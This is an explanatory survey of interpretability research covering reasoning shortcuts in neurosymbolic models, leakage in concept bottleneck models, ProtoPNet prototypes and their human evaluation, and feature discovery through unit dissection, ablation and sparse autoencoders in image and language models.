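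That shortcut works only if the network sees both digits at once. If it reads each digit separately with the same function, there are only four functions to consider: reading both kinds of digit correctly, swapping them, calling everything 0, or calling everything 1. The last two get some answers wrong, so the swap is the only shortcut left.

Marconato and colleagues report a simple condition for ruling out shortcuts in networks that read each item separately in this way. Any two different categories, each repeated to fill all the places in the input, must give different answers. XOR with two digits fails because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. Addition passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums. XOR with three digits would also pass, since 0, 0, 0 gives 0 and 1, 1, 1 gives 1. A network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would then get every answer wrong, so training would correct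 it.

When the condition holds, a low error on the answers guarantees a low error on the categories, but the guarantee weakens as the number of digits grows. With two digits, the upper limit on the category error falls with the square root of the answer error, so reducing the answer error a hundredfold lowers the limit only about tenfold.

Whether a network learns the right meanings also depends on its training data. Suppose a network that adds digits is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data rules out such misreadings. The network can get 5 + 5 = 10 right only if it reads 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

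Whether shortcuts exist therefore depends on the rules, the training data, the design of the network and the training objective, since engineers can reward the network for more than correct answers. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, a 2026 paper, traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as XOR treating 0 and 1 alike. Engineers can use its procedure before training to check whether the rules allow only the intended reading.

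### Measuring the gap on rsbench

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of eight tasks for comparing how well models do on answers and on categories. Three tasks involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, three involve logic and two involve driving. In one of the logic tasks, a model decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. It can confuse shape with colour when either would give the right answer. In the driving tasks, a model chooses among four actions using 20 categories, such as traffic lights of different colours.

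The gap between the two kinds of accuracy can reach 100 percentage points, as in the XOR swap. A network equally likely to learn any of the 16 readings that fit would give perfect answers but read only half of the digits correctly on average, which is no better than guessing. From the benchmark as a whole, Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that obtaining good categories is "a far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neural-symbolic models.

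The benchmark uses tasks chosen from those that allow shortcuts, so it can't show how often shortcuts occur in systems people use. Marconato and colleagues say this frequency is hard to estimate, although they list many experiments in which ordinary training produced shortcuts. In their 2023 paper, they had already found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets.

The suite also measures "collapse", or how much a network merges different true categories into one. The shortcut that turns the second digit into the answer uses only two of the four possible pairs, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swap uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect network's. Detecting the swap requires comparing the categories with correct labels.

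The countrss tool in rsbench estimates the number of shortcuts before training. Listing the possible readings soon becomes impractical, since three binary categories allow 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. The tool instead translates the problem into a logical formula and uses existing software to estimate how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network handles each category separately, so it leaves out shortcuts like the one in which the network reads the two digits together.

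### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models have some protection against swaps because they learn from labels for the properties. However, they are vulnerable to leakage, in which a unit can predict its own property correctly but also carry other information that the final layer uses.

Suppose a model has a unit for "brown wings" and classifies photographs of sparrows and wrens, all with brown wings. The unit outputs 0.93 for every sparrow and 0.97 for every wren. Anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", so the unit is always right about the wings. But the final layer can use a cutoff of 0.95 to identify every bird correctly. The model's explanation for its answer would then be the wing colour, which is the same in both species.

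*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the true properties allow:

leakage = max(accuracy with predicted properties − best possible accuracy with true properties, 0)

If sparrows and wrens are equally common, a classifier given only the true wing colour could be at most 50% accurate. The model is 100% accurate, so its leakage is 0.5.

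Leakage also undermines one attraction of these models, that a user can correct a property and get a better answer. If someone saw 0.93 for a sparrow and set it to 1, the correct value for a bird with brown wings, the final layer would change its answer to "wren". Unlike the swapped digits, the leaky unit fails the causal role test, because changing it has effects you wouldn't expect from its name.

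Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. both drew attention to leakage in 2021. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* credits this early work with identifying two causes. The predicted properties can encode more than their names suggest, and the final layer can use properties unrelated to the task.

A model's predictions of properties can be accurate and still carry other information, a problem called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the property "young". The paper tests for leakage by ranking the properties from least to most related to the answer. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the least related properties and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the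 predictions contain information that the true values do not.

Later researchers have used information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two such measures. The first is how much more information a predicted property carries about the answer than the property's true value does. The second is how much more information two predicted properties carry about each other than their true values do. A model without leakage would score 0 on both.

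| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model represents each property by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for other information than a single number does. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise reports that such models tend to amplify leakage. The table's figures come from one training run per design, so small differences may not mean much.

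The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from the properties. Extra information in the properties wouldn't improve its predictions. A low score on these leakage measures therefore doesn't show that the named properties explain the answer.

Methods for measuring leakage are still unsettled. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure's stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

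One remedy is to round each property to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. In the bird example, 0.93 and 0.97 would both become 1. This would remove the leak, but the model could no longer tell the species apart unless the designers added a property that distinguishes them. Removing a leak often lowers a model's accuracy, because some of that accuracy comes from the leak.

### What it costs to get the categories right

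The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the categories as well as the answers. The number of labels needed depends on the network. If the network processes each digit separately, a single labelled 0 is enough to rule out the XOR swap. If it processes both digits at once, each labelled pair rules out only half of the remaining solutions, so all four pairs need labels. With ten binary categories, such a network would need labels for all 1,024 combinations.

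The same counting rule gives the number of XOR solutions under several remedies. Each figure includes the correct one.

| Addition to training | Both digits read together | Each digit read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| Reconstruct the digits from the categories | 4 | 2 |
| Also predict whether both digits are 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Label the pair 0, 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Label all four pairs | 1 | 1 |

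Reading items separately reduces the number of solutions without extra labels. This is easy with two digits side by side, but in a street scene the network first has to find each object. Either people must draw boxes around the objects or another network must do it, and that network will make mistakes too.

Engineers can also have a large pretrained model supply the labels. This is cheaper, but Marconato and colleagues cite recent studies in which such models failed to recognise even some basic visual categories. In their summary of published results, category labels removed all the shortcuts in digit tasks and in two kinds of task with simple shapes, but not in a driving task based on real dashcam images.

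Training on several tasks at once works if the tasks treat the categories differently. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network trained to give the sum and to say whether the first digit is larger can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and his co-authors recommend replacing the comparison with the product. This rules out that shortcut, but the network could still exchange 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing either sum or either product, so their claim that only the correct reading then fits is not quite right for these two examples. Training on the sum, the product and the comparison together would leave only the correct reading. Each task needs its own labels, though, and it may be hard to find a natural task that removes the last shortcut.

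Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that must recreate the input from the categories. It can't do this well if different digits share a category, so reconstruction discourages collapse. But a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives the category "1", so reconstruction doesn't prevent the swap. Marconato and Teso (2023) discussed the limits of both reconstruction and category labels in an early short paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. A decoder also makes the model larger and harder to train, and recreating a whole street from a few categories is much harder than redrawing a digit.

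If the network has only swapped the names, someone can compare its categories with a few labelled examples after training and rename them. This would repair the swapped XOR network, but not one that had merged two digits into a single category, because the difference between them would be lost.

### Models that report doubt about their categories

Where shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which of its categories are doubtful. For example, an XOR network trained only on the answers, when shown a 1 and a 0, should give a probability of 0.5 to the correct reading (1, 0) and 0.5 to the swap (0, 1).

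Many neural-symbolic predictors can't represent uncertainty between the pairs 0, 1 and 1, 0, because they assume that the digits are independent given the image. If each digit has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, this assumption gives every pair a probability of 0.25, including 0, 0 and 1, 1. The network would then give the correct answer a probability of only 0.5. To raise that probability close to 1, it has to assign nearly all the probability to one of the two pairs, and in practice such predictors tend to be very confident about wrong categories.

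A method called bears trains several networks to recognise the categories and rewards them for finding different solutions. In the driving example, one network might mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty for pedestrians and red lights but low uncertainty for green lights, on which the networks agree. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which fills in the categories step by step so that each can depend on the others. In experiments it has matched or outperformed bears.

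Neither method corrects the categories, and both require more computation than an ordinary predictor. But they can reduce the number of labels needed to remove the shortcuts, because engineers can ask people to label only the categories the model is most uncertain about.

### When the network learns the rules too

All of this assumes that the rules are correct and fixed. Some models learn the rules along with the categories, as a concept bottleneck learns its final layer, and they can get both wrong. Suppose a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. If it represents even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, it can get every training answer right by subtracting the second number from the first. For the missing kind of pair, it would output −1, which isn't a possible answer.

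Marconato and colleagues call such failures joint reasoning shortcuts and say that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Category labels help less against them, because a model can recognise every category correctly and still learn the wrong rule, as this one does. It is unknown whether stronger remedies exist.

Language models that write their own categories and rules may have a related problem. Marconato and his co-authors describe work from 2025 in which researchers prompted models to solve a task by listing concepts and writing a program that used them. Some of the concepts had little connection to the input, yet the programs were still highly accurate. Those models had no fixed rules, so the method of counting solutions doesn't apply to them as it stands.

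## Prototype networks and whether people can use learned categories

A category's name can mislead a reader, as it did with the swapped digits. Some networks classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are stored patterns that each correspond to part of a real training photograph. Instead of relying on a name, a reader can look at that part of the photograph and the part of the new image that matched it.

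*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) uses psychology to argue for prototype-based explanations. People often judge what something is by how closely it resembles a mental stereotype, and doctors diagnose partly by comparing patients with "illness scripts", or mental prototypes of how a disease presents. If the network doesn't provide a prototype, users have to imagine their own and may rely on biased assumptions. Showing them the network's prototype could correct those assumptions, but only if the things the network treats as similar also seem similar to the user.

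### How ProtoPNet recognises a sparrow

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, labelled by species but not by parts such as heads or wings. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch.
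2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance, d², between every prototype and every patch.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps each prototype's highest score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

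where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and at −0.5 for every other species. With only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow's total would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow's would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The full network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.

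Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together to reduce wrong answers, pull at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and push every patch away from prototypes of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so every prototype has a picture. Finally, they adjust the weights on the scores.

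ProtoPNet, like ART, compares each input with stored patterns. Chen and colleagues stress that these comparisons produce the classification, whereas many other explanations are fitted to a network afterwards. ProtoPNet weakens Grossberg's contrast between ART and deep learning because it is a deep network with stored patterns that people can inspect. However, it acquires and uses those patterns differently from ART.

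| | Fuzzy ARTMAP | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stored patterns | Grows when no category matches well enough | Ten per species, fixed in advance |
| What each pattern records | A range for every feature | One patch of one training photograph |
| Source of the features | The engineer supplies them | The network learns them |
| What changes during learning | Only the winning category | The image network and all the prototypes |
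| What determines the answer | One winning category | A weighted sum over all the prototypes |

A ProtoPNet prototype is an actual example, unlike a Fuzzy ARTMAP box. But ProtoPNet compares lists of learned numbers, and the prototype's picture doesn't show what those numbers measure.

### A bird's head on its stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found patches that the network rated as similar but that look different to people, and patches that look similar to people but that the network rated as different.

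In their first experiment, they chose a prototype that the network had matched sensibly, such as a bird's head, and changed the photograph slightly so that the prototype would match a different part of the bird, such as its stomach. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a person wouldn't notice. The network could still predict the species correctly even though its explanation had become absurd.

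To measure how often this worked, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 photographs that the network classified correctly and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five moved, a generous criterion. The success rate was 99.5% with one image network and 93.0% with another. Training on altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

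The second experiment used an alteration more likely to happen by accident, JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint marks. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 unchanged. The network was 80–82% accurate, depending on the image network, when tested on photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% accurate on the original photographs.

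Half of the species had identical test photographs in both versions, so the whole drop came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The network had evidently learned to identify species by the compression marks, but its explanations still showed matching parts of birds. As with leakage in concept bottlenecks, the prototypes carried information that a reader wouldn't expect from looking at them.

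Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, brought accuracy to 75–78% on both test sets. It also made the similarity scores steadier, though not completely steady. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice a strange match than with birds.

### Clear, faithful and predictive explanations

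An explanation is clear if a reader can follow it and finds it plausible. It is faithful if it names what caused the output. It is predictive if it helps the reader work out what the network will do with other inputs.

The network trained on compressed photographs gave clear explanations, since anyone can see that one bird's head looks like another's. The explanations weren't fully faithful, because they left out the compression. They weren't predictive either, because a reader would expect the same answer for the original photograph, and the network often gave a different one. A complete list of the network's weights would be faithful, but no one could follow it or use it to make predictions by eye.

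Claim B, that learned categories make a network's behaviour explainable, requires explanations that are both faithful and predictive. Grossberg finds both qualities missing in deep learning. A few well-chosen pictures can show that an explanation is clear, but not that it is faithful or predictive.

Researchers call the predictive property "simulatability". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which people must change the input themselves to get a different output. For example, a doctor might have to say what blood pressure would change the hospital network's prediction for a patient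 from a short stay to a long one.

### What people made of prototypes in HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies that used bird photographs compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that count most towards a prediction. ProtoPNet shows patches of the photograph beside the prototypes they match. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a given prototype is present in the photograph.

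In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the one they thought was right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names to stop participants from relying on what they knew about birds. The distinction results below are for photographs that the network had classified correctly.

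| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right prediction picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's users accepted fewer wrong predictions than users of the other methods, but they still accepted more than half. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, ProtoPNet's users would have judged about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GradCAM's users did best on the distinction task, but when the network had made a mistake, only 26.4% of their choices were right, about the same as chance. Kim and colleagues didn't test the prototype methods on mistakes in this task.

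ProtoTree's users answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but were not significantly better than chance at judging ProtoTree's predictions. They understood decision trees, so their difficulty was probably with the pictures. The correlation between their ratings of how similar two image patches were and the network's scores was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. ProtoPNet's scores didn't significantly match people's ratings either. Across the studies, participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and slightly lower once they had seen their results.

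*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE didn't present prototypes the way the networks use them. HIVE hid the similarity scores, grouped the prototypes by class, and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. This is a fair criticism of HIVE as a test of the full explanation, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because of pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation for a single prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights. Someone with all the scores and weights could add them up and get the network's answer. For a new photograph, though, they would have to estimate the scores, and people's sense of similarity was a poor guide to those.

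HIVE also mostly measured whether people could tell if a prediction was right. Someone may be able to predict a network's output without knowing whether that output is correct. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the network's output from heatmaps, but not from prototypes.

### Newer tests of prediction

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict an AI's classifications. They showed 200 participants wavy lines and asked whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. A line belonged to class A if a particular stretch contained a peak, and to class B if it contained a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find, but a heatmap highlighted it. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true rule and could control how much of the highlighting fell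 on the correct stretch.

Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in people's accuracy between the 100% and 85% highlighting levels was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55%. Even with perfect highlighting, people fell roughly into two groups, one that predicted well and another that did little better than guessing. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so being able to predict an AI doesn't guarantee that someone can explain it.

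Baer and colleagues give good evidence that a faithful explanation can fail to help many readers predict the model's output, even when the rule is very simple. Their evidence about learned categories is only indirect, because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. A prototype shows both, so it might help more people.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing claim B. Two groups of 25 people tried to predict the decisions of a network that drives a simulated racing car, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. One group saw prototype images from the network, and the other was told that no explanation was available. The prototypes helped people predict when the car would fail but didn't increase their overall confidence. This is encouraging because it tests whether people can predict what the network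 will do, not just whether its explanation looks reasonable to them. But the groups were small, and the study can't show that prototypes work better than heatmaps or rules because it only compared them with no explanation.

*Tell me why* (2025) also tests whether prototypes make sense to people. For each prototype, researchers collected 50 images in which it had contributed to the prediction and checked whether a single human category, such as a bird's breast, covered them. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one category. This suggests that people can often say what a prototype stands for, which is half of the readability test. The study didn't examine the effect of showing prototypes as explanations.

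In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two explanations better matched an image. One came from the classes the network had activated most strongly and the other from random classes. The results suggest the explanations carry useful information, but telling a likely class from a random one is much easier than telling two kinds of sparrow apart.

A ProtoPNet prototype passes the tests for identity and reference but fails the combination test, because its score is used only as a term in a fixed sum. It has a causal role, though not always the one people would infer from its picture, and it is only partly readable.

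### How researchers evaluate rules

A rule avoids the problem of visual similarity, because a doctor and the network would apply "aged 20 to 60" to the same people. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research) reviewed 273 studies that used rules, decision trees, logic or other symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. When researchers extract rules from a trained network, they usually measure how closely the rules' predictions match the network's (fidelity), how many cases the rules cover, and how long the list of rules is.

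Rules can have high fidelity without being faithful in the sense used here. Rules about the shapes of birds' heads could reproduce every answer of the network trained on compressed photographs, as long as the test photographs were compressed too. The length of a list of rules is also only a rough guide to whether anyone understands it, and lists short enough to read tend to miss unusual cases.

None of these measurements requires a human reader. The review's abstract gives the percentage of studies that used each type of design, but says only that "human-subject studies are scarce". Stan and colleagues recommend user studies for high-stakes applications, but they also conclude that prototype-based designs, including ProtoTree, give explanations that remain legible and stay stable when the data change. The HIVE results are evidence against ProtoTree's legibility, and the compression experiment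 shows that ProtoPNet, a closely related design, can be unstable.

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting it. Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) with 3,800 participants. Those who saw a transparent model were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information and stayed too close to the model's answer.

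HIVE, the wavy-line experiment and the racing study used other kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether a doctor could predict a Fuzzy ARTMAP network's output from its rules. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could give doctors the rules and a set of new patients, then ask what the network will predict for each patient and what change would alter that prediction. They could include patients the rules alone don't settle, such as those who fall outside every box. With the diabetes data, they could also compare Fuzzy ARTMAP's rules with μARTMAP's shorter list.

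## Features found inside image and language models

ProtoPNet's designers decided in advance that every species would have ten prototypes. An ordinary deep network has no parts like these. Engineers choose its layers and the answers it should give, and training determines what the layers compute. Grossberg thinks this leaves a person nothing to inspect. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks for "features", which are units, or patterns across several units, that respond to some property of the input.

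### Single units in image classifiers

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that a network trained only to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms, contained units that detected objects, even though nobody had labelled objects in its training photographs. To find out what a unit detected, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and asked people what the parts it responded to had in common. If more than 75% showed the same kind of object, the unit counted as a detector for it. For one unit, 84% showed lamps.

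Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They used a large set of images in which people had marked nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method takes the strongest 0.5% of its responses, marks where in the images they occur, and compares those areas with the areas people marked for each concept:

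score = area in both / area in either

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one. This threshold is low. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and the two areas share 80 pixels, the score is 80/1,920, or just over 0.04. The unit would count as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it highlights are not lamps. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

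Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by a person.

They also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They rotated the layer's activity at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reversed it in the next layer would give exactly the same answers. But the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with single units, and two networks that perform identically can differ greatly in how easy their units are to interpret.

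### The butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, doubted that these units detect objects. They studied AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, using 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. One unit looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly showed Monarchs.

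Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the set, though, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues then looked for the activation cutoff that best separated Monarchs from everything else, and more than 99% of the photographs above it were not of Monarchs.

That last figure partly reflects how rare Monarchs were, at about one photograph in 580. If just one in ten of the other photographs had activated the unit, those that did would have outnumbered the Monarchs by nearly 60 to 1. The unit does carry information about butterflies, but anyone who took its activation to mean "Monarch" would nearly always be wrong. A reader who had seen only the top 60 photographs would have no reason to expect that.

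Gale and colleagues found no unit in the layers they examined that responded more strongly to every member of one class than to everything else. Three units in newer networks that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors did not meet this standard either. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other things.

They also had a second network generate pictures that activated each unit as strongly as possible, and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common. For 59% of AlexNet's output units, at least 80% of volunteers said yes. In the two hidden layers they tested, this was true of fewer than 5% of units.

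### What happens when researchers remove a unit

If a unit stands for a category that the network uses, removing it should do harm. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was and then held its activity at zero. Their index is

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and r is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

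Morcos and colleagues found that selective units mattered no more than others. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks that had learned to generalise.

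Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide damage to one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing a unit often hurts a few particular classes, even when overall accuracy barely changes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, replied that those classes don't always include the one the unit responds to most, and that small gains elsewhere can cancel the loss. They also thought the method was too limited, because removing a unit from a trained network can show whether the network relies on it now, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place.

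Researchers trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from the results that networks don't need class-selective units and that learning them can make a network worse. It also cites a study of language networks in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing others, so the finding may not hold for every kind of network.

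Psychologists had argued for years about one-unit codes, in which a single unit stands for one familiar thing, such as a word, much as a category node does in ART. Mike Page (2000) defended models that use them. Jeffrey Bowers, who later worked with Gale, argued in 2009 that highly selective neurons in the brain support this view. David Plaut and James McClelland (2010) replied that codes spread over many units can also produce selective neurons, and that it is hard to say what the unit in a one-unit code means. Bowers and his colleagues later found perfectly selective units in small networks that had to remember several words at once, but not in networks that handled one word at a time. They think separate units prevent the words from blending together. An image classifier handles one image at a time, which could explain why AlexNet had no such units, though Gale and colleagues acknowledge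 that the difference in size between the networks might also explain it.

The butterfly unit passes the identity test and has some causal role, but its reference is imprecise and its obvious label is misleading. These experiments don't test combination.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several neurons.

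Suppose a layer has two neurons. Korean text activates them in the proportions (1, 0), citations in (0.6, 0.8), and web requests in (0, 1). The first neuron then responds to both Korean text and citations, which are unrelated. But each of the three features has its own direction, so a later layer can distinguish them by using the activations of both neurons.

This works only if the features are rarely active together. Korean text at strength 3 and a web request at strength 4 would together give the activity (3, 4), the same as a citation at strength 5. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that without this sparsity, interference between the features would cancel any benefit from packing them in.

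Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, as in the upper layer of a simple ART network, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one input, the model predicts that word perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the inputs, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two unrelated inputs therefore gives a lower loss. The argument depends on the loss function that language models use, so it doesn't carry over to ART, but it shows that a neuron can still have more than one meaning when only one neuron is active at a time.

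### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If the features are directions, researchers have to recover them from the mixed activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train for this after the language model is finished. It rewrites the model's activity x as a weighted sum of directions from a large "dictionary":

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates each fᵢ from x with one layer of weights and sets any negative result to zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the loss:

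loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the activity. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.

Take the activity (3, 4) from the two-neuron example, with b at zero and λ at 0.1. The three directions all have length 1.

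| Active features | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation at 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Korean text at 3 and web request at 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Web request at 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Two of the explanations reconstruct the activity perfectly, and the sparsity penalty favours the one with a single feature. The loss is slightly lower still when the citation feature's activation is 4.95, so the method tends to underestimate how active a feature is. If the text was actually a web request containing some Korean, the autoencoder would have wrongly detected a citation. The researchers chose to favour explanations with few features, and this gives the right answer only to the extent that the model's own features are sparse.

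Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They wanted to describe when each feature is active and how it affects the output, and they wanted the two descriptions to agree. This comes close to requiring reference, causal role and readability together.

### Evidence that the features behave like symbols

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from that small model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, their employer. They trained three autoencoders on activity from the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or part of a word), and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity.

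Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones were on other bridges and landmarks. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other features responded to more abstract things, such as security flaws in computer code.

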